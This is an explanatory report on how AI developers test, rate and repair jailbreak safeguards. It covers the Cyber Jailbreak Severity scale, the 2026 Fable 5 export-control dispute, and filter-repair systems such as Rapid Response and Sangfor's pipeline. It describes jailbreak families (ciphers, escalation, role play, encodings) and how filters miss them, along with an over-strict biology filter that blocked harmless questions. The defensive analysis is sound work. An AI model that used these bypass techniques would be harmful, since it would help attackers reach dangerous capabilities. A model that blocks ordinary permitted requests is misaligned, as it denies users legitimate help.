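### What the companies promise

Company frameworks are older than most of these rules. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Current versions include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models. The table separates these two companies' and OpenAI's promises about protections from their promises about capabilities.

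| Company | Protections | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Discusses how well they work in a risk report every three to six months, and continually assesses the threat of jailbreaks | Covers test results in the same reports, and publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | Red-teams them continuously, and reviews them if it finds evidence that they aren't working | Runs automated tests before each covered release, and deeper studies when needed |
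| Google | Tests them before releasing models with dangerous capabilities, and may update them after monitoring | Assesses each new frontier model before release, and later versions if their abilities have grown enough to affect the safety case |

Anthropic has to publish a report every three to six months, which is the only fixed interval in the table. The report has to discuss how effective the company's protections are, but Anthropic doesn't have to run a new round of attacks each time. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so readers may be relying on seven-month-old information just before the next one comes out.

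Anthropic also promises to keep its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. That is a useful minimum, but attackers now know more and have better tools than when Anthropic tested those classifiers. A filter that matches the old one could still be easier to break now than the old one was then. Anthropic says it can't guarantee results against "continually adaptive attackers." One of its goals is to have an internal red team that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties, which would make it less dependent on outsiders to find problems.

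OpenAI used to check its protections by repeating its capability tests on the protected model. Its 2025 framework calls this approach flawed and replaces it with separate tests of each safeguard. This is a clear improvement, because a model can refuse every plain question in a capability test and still answer the same questions inside a jailbreak. Possible measures include how much effort red-teamers need to succeed, how many jailbreaks turn up in real use and how long the company takes to fix a new one. The framework also replaced scheduled safety drills with continuous red-teaming. This avoids long waits between drills, but a slowdown in testing is harder for outsiders to notice than a missed date.

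OpenAI has to reconsider its safeguards when a significant new feature makes the old assessment inapplicable, even if the model is no more capable. It also expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next with little new stress-testing. Reuse is sensible for account checks and human review but riskier for a probe, which may need a new threshold after a model update.

In May 2026 OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with SB 53 and the EU Code. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. OpenAI may decide at any of these reviews that no update is necessary.

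Google gives more detail about capabilities. It compares new versions of a model with the last one it fully assessed, and may run quick, automated versions of its danger tests to decide whether another full assessment is needed. It may also test more often if models are improving faster than expected. Its main commitment on protections after launch is weaker. Google may update those protections and its assessment of the remaining risk in response to monitoring, which includes information about incidents. Google and OpenAI review their frameworks at least once a year.

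A rise in a chatbot's capability is a good reason to re-test its protections, because a successful jailbreak could then do more damage. But protections can also fail without a rise in capability. An update can make a probe less reliable without making the chatbot more dangerous, and attackers can find a way past a filter even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

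## Judging how serious a new jailbreak is

The severity of a jailbreak is the harm it lets an attacker do beyond what they could already do. Finding a way past a filter in a re-test doesn't tell the provider how severe the jailbreak is. The attack success rate doesn't measure severity either, because it counts every harmful answer equally.

Suppose one jailbreak works 95% of the time but yields only hacking advice found in any textbook. Another works 2% of the time but, when it does, gets the chatbot to find an unknown flaw in software that thousands of banks use. An attacker would need 50 attempts on average with the second, and a simple program could make them in an hour. A provider that ranked its repairs by success rate would fix the less dangerous jailbreak first.

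### Bypasses that expose little

A filter with a wide safety margin blocks many requests that are probably innocent, so getting past it isn't always dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic listed which cybersecurity requests Fable 5's filter should stop. In the table, "dual use" means useful for both attack and defence, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
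|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

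Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it mainly unblocks requests in the safety margin. A test suite that counts every request the filter should have blocked will still record those requests as misses, so the false negative rate can rise even though attackers have gained nothing useful. Testers can tell when this has happened if they also record which category each missed request belongs to.

A bypass may also defeat only one layer of protection. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the hacker had gotten past the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly all chatbots, but hadn't disabled the separate filters. Anthropic also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the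 rest contained only public information.

If that is right, nothing serious got out. But Anthropic concluded that there had been no jailbreak, because a true one would have to give meaningful help with something dangerous. This makes severity part of the definition. It is clearer to call anything that defeats a protection a jailbreak and then argue about its severity, which requires a scale.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

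Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale in the same July announcement. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access to Anthropic's strongest models for cyberdefence. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for informational findings, and the others run from low (CJS-1) to critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

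An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers significantly speed up the work of experts | Public tools or weaker models can already do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many kinds of target and task | It works on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two and takes little skill with chatbots | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
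| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using chatbots. A jailbreak that only a prompting specialist can operate may still save an expert hacker weeks of work. The assessor combines the scores in three steps:

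1. Score the capability gain. If it is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its other qualities.
2. Otherwise, add up the four scores. The total determines a provisional level.
3. Raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger. The assessor may not lower it.

A single alarming result, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, can justify a higher level even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The level can also be raised if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

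Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. For example, if each point triples the risk, two points multiply it by nine. A capability gain of zero needs a special rule because it should make the whole risk zero, and adding zero to the other three scores would not do that. It is still a guess that a point of discoverability raises the risk as much as a point of capability gain.

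Capability gain is the hardest axis to score because the assessor has to test how people or programs do on the same task without the jailbreak. Suppose an expert with public tools needs 40 hours to find a certain flaw. After an hour of prompting, a jailbroken model lists 20 possible flaws, only one of which is real, and each takes two hours to check. The expert will need about 22 hours on average, so the jailbreak makes the work a little under twice as fast. If the model had listed only the real flaw, the expert would have needed three hours, making the work about thirteen times as fast. This is why Anthropic lowers the score for techniques that produce many useless answers.

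### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real and very serious flaw in widely used logging software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it when it became public in December 2021, so a jailbreak that let a model find it then would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak with the same result gives no capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

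A provider that rated a jailbreak last year therefore can't assume that the rating still applies. Better public tools lower it, but several other changes raise it:

| What happens | Axis affected | Effect on severity |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools learn to do the same task | Capability gain | Lower |
| The provider upgrades the chatbot, and the jailbreak still works | Capability gain | Higher |
| Researchers find that the technique works on other tasks | Breadth | Higher |
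| Somebody packages the technique as a ready-made program | Ease of weaponisation | Higher |
| Somebody posts the technique online | Discoverability | Higher |

A provider may leave a jailbreak unrepaired because its chatbot knows nothing dangerous, and can then easily overlook that the same jailbreak may become severe as soon as a more capable model goes live. Providers should therefore re-rate open findings as part of the tests they run before every upgrade.

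The rule against lowering a level seems to conflict with the Log4Shell example unless the rule applies only within a single assessment and each later assessment starts afresh with the tools available at the time. Under that reading, every rating needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison so readers can tell why it changed.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic wrote the draft after a dispute with the US government over how serious one jailbreak was. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the government, the British AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, none of them had found a universal jailbreak. In the month before the launch, the company also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It released Fable 5 on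 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a few trusted partners could use.

By that Friday, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. Their technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

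Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials presented their evidence only verbally. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive*, citing Axios, reports that the administration was worried about a jailbreak that reportedly got around the filters for cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the concern as one of national security, because a model that can help people attack computers is dangerous in the wrong hands.

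Accounts of how broadly the jailbreak worked differ widely. A technique that worked in all three fields would be close to universal, but the one Anthropic reviewed essentially had the model read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Part of the dispute may therefore have been about the facts rather than about how much risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's main reply was that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the flaws in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

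This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers very little. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because finding easy flaws doesn't show whether the technique would also have uncovered hard ones. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but a sceptic would want to know how hard the company tried to elicit them. The exploit code is also more awkward for Anthropic than the flaws, because the company described what the technique unlocked as routine defensive work, yet its own July list puts writing exploits in the high-risk category.

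Anthropic then trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same code in Anthropic's tests. Unless its own safeguards also block the request, the user may get a similar answer despite the repair. That supports Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, but it also makes the repair look more useful for reassuring officials than for stopping attackers.

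The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both are "extraordinarily strong." Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also attributes this account to the company, which had an obvious interest in sharing it. If the account is accurate, the government's testers thought highly even of the safeguards whose failure had led to the ban.

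### Does one bypass justify a recall?

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard would stop essentially all new releases by leading developers. Infosecurity magazine reported on 15 June that cybersecurity experts were also urging the government to lift the ban.

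If officials wanted a model whose safeguards nobody could bypass, they were asking for something no developer has achieved. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, among models released up to October 2025. Anthropic says narrower jailbreaks work against every safeguard the industry uses. Resilient Cyber also reports that in June Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

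The proof shows that some prompt will get through, which is a good reason to reject a standard of zero bypasses. It doesn't help anyone choose a better standard, because it doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find that prompt or how much harm the answer would do.

Officials could defend a short suspension for further testing without demanding a perfect filter. Three days after the launch, they knew of one bypass and had little way of knowing whether it was the worst. Even a harmless bypass reveals a gap, and somebody else may find a more dangerous use for it. That risk mattered here because Anthropic considered the model behind the filter too dangerous to release widely without safeguards. The case for a pause weakens with each test that finds nothing worse, and withholding the details from the people best placed to run those tests made it weaker from the start.

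The government eventually accepted much less than perfection, lifting the controls when the new classifier stopped one known technique in over 99% of cases, even though Anthropic still predicted more jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement doesn't specify what a model has to do to win approval.

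One alternative is to judge developers by their defences. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI announced a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that consists entirely of protections competing developers already use. Developers can meet such a standard, and an inspector can check whether they have. But a developer with every protection on the list could still face a severe jailbreak, so the government would also need a way to rate severity.

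### A developer that rates its own failures

Developers have a reason to understate the severity of what outside testers find, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand such testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make this point from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and reports that these developers listen to its findings but dispute the severity. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent Elon Musk's AI company evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on chemical weapons, and received only an automated reply.

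Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale because most developers grade jailbreaks by secret rules, and one company may have little interest in a finding that another treats as top severity. A published scale lets outsiders check the reasoning, though it doesn't stop a developer from choosing convenient scores.

The rule against lowering a level offers less protection than it appears to, because it applies only after the developer has scored the four axes. Capability gain is the easiest axis to score too low. A public jailbreak that works first time on a wide range of tasks would get full marks on the other three axes, but if the developer scores its capability gain as zero, it is rated CJS-0. If the developer scored the gain as one, the other three scores would count toward the total.

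The scale's origin is also a reason for caution. Anthropic drafted it just after defending itself by arguing that weaker models could do the same, and the scale now makes that comparison an axis that can cancel all the others. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon finding would be CJS-0. Jailbreaks should still be compared with existing tools, but the company whose product failed shouldn't make the final judgment. The same problem affects Anthropic's claim in September that it had no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, since readers can't tell how Anthropic would have rated a borderline case.

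Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only if its leaders signed off, and it would have to publish how often this happened. In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to grade reports and notify every affected developer. A centre at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of software flaws in this way since 1988. FAR.AI, which Gleave heads, could gain from a larger role for outside testers, but the incentive he describes is real.

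Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system in November 2026. Much like Anthropic's draft, it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A common system should make ratings easier to compare between companies, but ownership would be shared only among the companies whose models it rates. Resilient Cyber would prefer the system to belong to an organisation with wider membership. It suggests OWASP, a non-profit software security group that has a draft scoring system for AI flaws in general. The Resilient Cyber article's author is a founding member of that OWASP project.

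### Which tools count as available?

Even an independent assessor would have to decide what to compare a jailbreak with. When Anthropic defended Fable 5, it included several of its own models in the comparison. This is reasonable because attackers can use those models too, but it also means a developer can make future jailbreaks count as less severe by selling a capable model with weaker protections.

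A harder question is whether to count what rival models do for ordinary users or what they do once jailbroken. In FAR.AI's tests, breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, so an assessor could argue that whatever those models can provide is already available. But a new jailbreak might work on five companies' models at once. If each company then compared its own model with the other four in their jailbroken state, all five would find a capability gain of zero and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, even though attackers had gained something that nobody could obtain the day before.

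A competing method gives nearly the opposite result. In *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that Mozilla started, rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects. The rating also depends on how easily an attacker can aim the jailbreak at new subjects. 0DIN would therefore treat the five-company jailbreak as especially serious.

Comparing a jailbroken model with its rivals helps to decide whether one company should withdraw its model, because a recall achieves little if attackers can switch to another. Counting the models a technique affects is better for judging how dangerous it is to the public. An assessor could do both by comparing the jailbroken model with rivals whose protections are working normally, and separately reporting how many of those rivals the same technique defeats.

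Anthropic's scoring also limits the top score for capability gain to answers that help experts or match their work. A jailbreak that only helps beginners scores lower, although beginners far outnumber experts and may get little use from public information they can't follow. A low score is easier to defend if the assessor has tested beginners as well as experts.

### Severity depends on the product

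CJS levels also leave out where the chatbot is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in a model that can act on a company's live computer systems without supervision. Anthropic can't know how every customer uses its models, so a single level from the developer can only be a starting point.

Software security has had the same trouble with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic cites CVSS as a precedent. Many organisations used the scores to decide what to repair first, although the basic score doesn't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected computer. Resilient Cyber reports that the US government has stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS. A later system predicts the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within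 30 days, and reportedly lets organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

None of the four CJS axes measures whether attackers are already using a jailbreak. But in its June outline, Anthropic gave active use in an attack on power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class, for which it promises to start work on countermeasures immediately. To predict misuse as software specialists do, providers would need records of which jailbreaks attackers use, and they can count only the ones they notice. Until better records exist, a company that builds on another developer's model will have to adjust the developer's rating itself, starting with what its chatbot can access and what it can do without human approval.

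## Repairing a filter and checking the repair

When a jailbreak is serious enough to justify repairing the filter, the provider can block the reported prompt, train the filter to recognise the whole attack family, or improve the filter in general.

The provider can block the reported prompt within minutes by adding its text to a list, and the filter then rejects close matches. This affects almost no other users, but an attacker can often get around it by rewording the prompt, so it is mainly useful as a stopgap.

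Repairing a filter to cover a whole family of jailbreaks takes longer than blocking a single prompt, because the filter has to learn what the variants have in common. Anthropic's June repair of Fable 5 falls somewhere between the two, since it targeted one reported technique.

Developers can make general improvements to a filter without waiting for a new jailbreak. For its August biology classifier, Anthropic spent several weeks describing harmless uses in more detail in the rules and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment.

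A provider can also make all three repairs in turn, blocking the prompt the same day, covering related prompts within days and improving the rules in the next major version.

### Learning a family from one example

The idea of teaching a filter a whole jailbreak family from a few examples goes back to Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They suggested that developers stop looking for an unbeatable defence and get better at quick repairs. Their best method works as follows:

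1. The provider finds one successful example of each new attack strategy. Peng and colleagues used six strategies, including ciphers and gradual escalation.
2. A language model imitates each example, asking for other harmful things in the same style. It makes 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. The provider trains the filter on these imitations and on harmless prompts from real chatbot users.
4. The provider sets the threshold so that the filter refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

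The repair cut the success rate of the six strategies by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three chatbots. For altered versions that the filter had never seen, such as a different cipher, the factor was more than 15. If 48% of attacks had succeeded before the repair, about 0.2% of the familiar ones and 3% of the altered ones would succeed afterwards.

When Peng and colleagues trained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks, familiar and altered combined, still succeeded. Training it with all the imitations reduced this to 1.3%. They also had a language model write text-matching rules, which worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on altered ones.

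Rapid repair depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak, which the experiment did not test because it supplied the examples. Repair also comes too late if a single answer can cause great harm. It is more useful when an attacker needs many exchanges, or tries a jailbreak on something minor before using it for something dangerous. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how a filter learns may be able to design attacks around it.

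### Letting the filter notice new attacks

Later systems try to find the examples automatically. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) motivate one such system, *AdaptiveGuard*, by the weakness of Meta's LlamaGuard against unfamiliar attacks. They contrast LlamaGuard's reported accuracy of up to 95% with a low of 12%, but the two figures come from different tests. In their own test, LlamaGuard blocked 72% of plain harmful requests and 12% of the same requests in encoded form, so the fair comparison is a drop of 60 percentage points, which is still very large.

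AdaptiveGuard is a small filter that measures how far each prompt lies from its training data. If a prompt is unusual enough, the filter treats it as a new kind of attack and trains on it. Across ten attack types, AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, each using a single prompt. The slowest attack type took 38 updates. LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four.

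Repairing the filter in two updates would be almost instant, but every prompt in that experiment was a known attack. The detector's published precision and recall imply that it also flags about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. In a million requests containing 100 attacks, it would flag about 95 attacks and 35,000 ordinary prompts. If the filter learned to block everything the detector flagged, it would learn mostly from ordinary prompts, so someone has to sort the flagged prompts first.

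The plain requests that the detector uses as its reference were also all under 100 characters, to match typical questions from a toll-road company's customers. Many jailbreaks are much longer, so the detector may partly be recognising length.

Besides missing Sangfor's two kinds of misinformation, AdaptiveGuard flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples of Sangfor's other four threats.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by keeping a library of known jailbreaks and comparing each new prompt with it. A second check examines the chatbot's answers. When this check catches an attack that the first one missed, the system adds the prompt to the library. When the system started with no stored knowledge, its detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

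With a full library, the filter caught every attack based on two well-known templates, but only 70% to 77% of attacks from PAIR, a program that keeps rewriting its prompts. Chang and colleagues deliberately tested the filter with older, weakly protected chatbots, so the results may not carry over to current products. The feedback also misses any attack that gets past both checks, so that attack never enters the library.

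### Sangfor's repair system

Sangfor has updated its commercial filter mainly with a largely automated system since April 2026. The system handles new jailbreak techniques differently from new categories of harm.

Staff find the new techniques themselves, in customers' reports, red-teaming exercises, research papers and security forums. Ming and colleagues consider jailbreaks too varied for reliable automatic detection. Staff then write a description and collect at least 30 examples.

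New categories of harm usually come to light when a customer complains, but the system also searches for ones that nobody has named. It converts each conversation x into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the ten most similar training examples, x₁ to x₁₀. The novelty score is their average distance from the conversation,

s(x) = (1/10) × Σᵢ [1 − cos(x, xᵢ)],

where cos is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. The system keeps a conversation if its score is higher than 99% of the scores that training examples get when compared with one another. It then groups similar conversations and sends any group of at least 30 to staff, who decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask, or noise.

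Requiring 30 conversations saves staff from investigating every oddity but delays the discovery of rare threats. If one request in 100,000 belongs to a new category, the system will need about three million requests to collect 30 of them.

Once staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the models work out how it changes a text and apply the same changes to plain requests that already have labels. They also disguise harmless requests this way, so the filter can learn that classical Chinese, for example, is no reason to block a prompt.

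For a new category of harm, the harmless examples cover the same topic as the harmful ones. A harmful request might be for a betting strategy, and its harmless counterpart for material that discourages gambling. Software checks the examples and has the models replace faulty ones.

The system then selects examples by having the current filter judge each one eight times. An example counts as hard if the filter makes even one mistake or its average confidence is 80% or less. The system keeps every hard example and adds some easy ones. It adds half as many easy examples as hard ones for the label that the filter handles better, and a quarter as many for the other label.

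Suppose the filter misses many gambling requests, so there are 1,200 hard harmful examples and 400 hard harmless ones. The system adds 300 easy harmful examples and 200 easy harmless ones. The ratio of harmful to harmless examples falls from 3 to 2.5, which makes the retrained filter less likely to overcorrect by blocking everything about gambling.

Sangfor scores the retrained filter by F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

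F1 = 2c / (2c + b + m),

where c is the number of attacks caught, b the number of harmless requests blocked and m the number of attacks missed. A version qualifies for release if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new examples. Otherwise the filter gets an extra round of training that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. Staff take over if a second attempt fails.

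A repair takes about 16 hours, including two hours of staff time, or 24 with the extra training. Doing the same work by hand took Sangfor 40 to 90 hours. These times don't include the wait before staff notice a threat and collect examples, which could be much longer than the repair.

Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. Staff had previously closed three or four a month. The exception was an attack in a language that the example-writing models handle poorly.

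### How well the repairs worked

Ming and colleagues published F1 scores for six of the threats. The fixed filters in the table are eight publicly available ones that nobody updated for the test.

| Threat | Sangfor in March | Sangfor after six repairs | Best fixed filter | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
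| Safety misinformation | 61.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

Sangfor built the filter, chose the threats and ran the tests, which mostly use traffic from its own customers. The filters that weren't updated also had not been trained on Sangfor's categories, some of which follow Chinese content rules that a foreign company wouldn't try to enforce. The table is therefore better evidence that the repairs worked than that Sangfor's filter is the best. The company has released the test sets, so outsiders can check the scores.

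Tests on three published attacks are more informative about unfamiliar variants, because none of the prompts came from Sangfor's traffic. These test sets contain no harmless prompts, so the F1 scores convert directly into detection rates. Detection rose from about 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 70% to 94% for role play and from 56% to 86% for logical notation. The repaired filter still misses about 6% to 14% of the attacks, depending on the type.

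Ming and colleagues also tested how the choice of training examples affects a repair. The table shows their results for gambling.

| Examples used | Number | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (March version) | 0 | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| All | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard ones only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Hard ones, with the two rates for easy ones swapped | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
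| Sangfor's selection | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

Sangfor's selection barely differs from using all the examples, since 1.5% and 2.0% are six and eight of the 399 harmless prompts. Its main benefit is cutting the training data by almost a third. However, leaving out the easy examples clearly hurts the repair. Swapping the rates also hurt the gambling repair but lowered F1 by only 1.2 points for role play, so the evidence that the direction matters is weaker.

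### Forgetting old attacks

A filter trained only on a new attack may get worse at recognising old ones. Sangfor tries to prevent this by starting each repair from the original base model and training on the examples from every previous round. After all six repairs, the F1 score for each threat was at most 0.6 points below its level right after the repair for that threat. Scores on six general safety tests fell by at most 0.2 points.

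Sangfor's release rule allows larger losses than these results show. It compares each version only with the one before, so a filter could lose four points on an old threat in each of five rounds, 20 points in total, and still pass every time. Comparing each new version's score with the best earlier score would prevent this.

The extra training can also weaken a filter against attacks that are in neither the old tests nor the new ones, and Sangfor's rule wouldn't catch this. In the role-play round, the training raised the score on role play from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved the scores on all earlier threats. But the score on mathematical notation, which the filter hadn't yet trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7.

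AdaptiveGuard limits forgetting by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. After learning new attacks, it had an F1 score of 85% on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 80% when Yang and colleagues retrained the whole filter. They interpret the difference as better retention of old knowledge.

But the test contains 640 harmful prompts and 314 harmless ones. If F1 was calculated with harmful prompts as the positive class, as is usual, a filter that blocked everything would score 1,280/1,594, or about 80%. The fully retrained filter scored almost the same after learning each of the ten attacks. It may therefore have learned to block nearly everything, which would be unsurprising since its training updates contained only attacks.

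Yang and colleagues also updated one filter for all ten attacks in turn, and it caught every test attack. However, after each update they tested it only on the attack it had just learned, so the perfect scores don't show whether it could still detect the first attack after learning the tenth.

### Blocking harmless requests

Repairing a filter may also make it block harmless requests that resemble the new attack. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in a filter that Uber uses to keep its chatbots to their intended tasks. The filter is a language model that follows a written list of allowed requests. Adding a list of forbidden requests raised the share of attacks it caught from 97.0% to 99.2%, but also raised the share of legitimate messages it blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. At those rates, in 100,000 requests containing 100 attacks, the second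 list would stop about two more attacks and block about 4,600 more legitimate requests.

Fable 5's filtering was strict from the start. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the day after the launch was announced, asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic soon fixed that example. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But the company was blocking almost all biology questions, so a biology student would have triggered them much more often than the average suggests.

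The June repair increased false alarms in programming. The August update reduced them in biology, although Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research. The company defended the strict launch filter by saying the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

Anthropic repaired the reported jailbreak in less than three weeks but took about two months to relax the biology filter, partly because it is harder to decide what to allow across a whole science than to block one technique. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than the company's less capable model Opus 5. On its help page for versions up to Fable 5.2, Anthropic says it is still working to reduce false alarms.

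### Checks before release

A repaired filter needs tests for both costs, as well as for the attack that prompted the repair.

| Check | What the provider tests | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New family | New examples of the reported attack | The filter memorised its training examples |
| Unseen variants | The same principle in another form, such as a different code or language | The filter learned the attack's surface features |
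| Anchor set | Unchanged prompts from earlier tests | The filter forgot old attacks |
| Harmless look-alikes | Harmless requests with the same style or topic | The filter blocks the style or topic itself |
| Fresh adaptive attempt | Red-teamers who adjust their attacks to the repaired filter | An attacker can easily get around the repair |

The first two tests must exclude training examples and rewordings of them. When Pal and colleagues at Uber split data between development and testing, they keep near-duplicates together, along with all variants from one attack campaign. They use separate test collections for clear-cut cases, attacks and real traffic, and a new version has to pass all three.

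Each check needs its own pass mark, set in advance. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless look-alikes. A filter that catches every attack but blocks 105 of the look-alikes has an F1 score of 95, so it would meet Sangfor's standard for a new threat. Separate limits on missed attacks and false alarms would catch the excessive blocking.

The adaptive attempt should include the people who found the original jailbreak, because they already know where to look. If they took ten hours to find it, another ten hours without success would be weak evidence that the repair worked. Assuming a constant success rate, the rule of three implies that red-teamers would need about 30 hours without a success to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the repaired filter is as easy to break as before. Sangfor's published tests use fixed prompts, so they don't show how long its repairs would withstand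 adaptive attacks.

A filter that passes can then run in shadow mode, judging real traffic without blocking anything. Uber compares its decisions with the current filter's and analyses the disagreements. This is a good way to find harmless requests that the new version would block, but it misses attacks that both versions allow. A person must approve each new version before it goes live. Uber then uses it on a limited share of traffic and keeps the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

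Attackers can use the jailbreak while the provider is testing the repair. For a severe jailbreak, it may be better to release a rough repair after a few hours of automated tests and accept more false alarms for a while. The provider should set a date for replacing that repair and finish the remaining checks before then.
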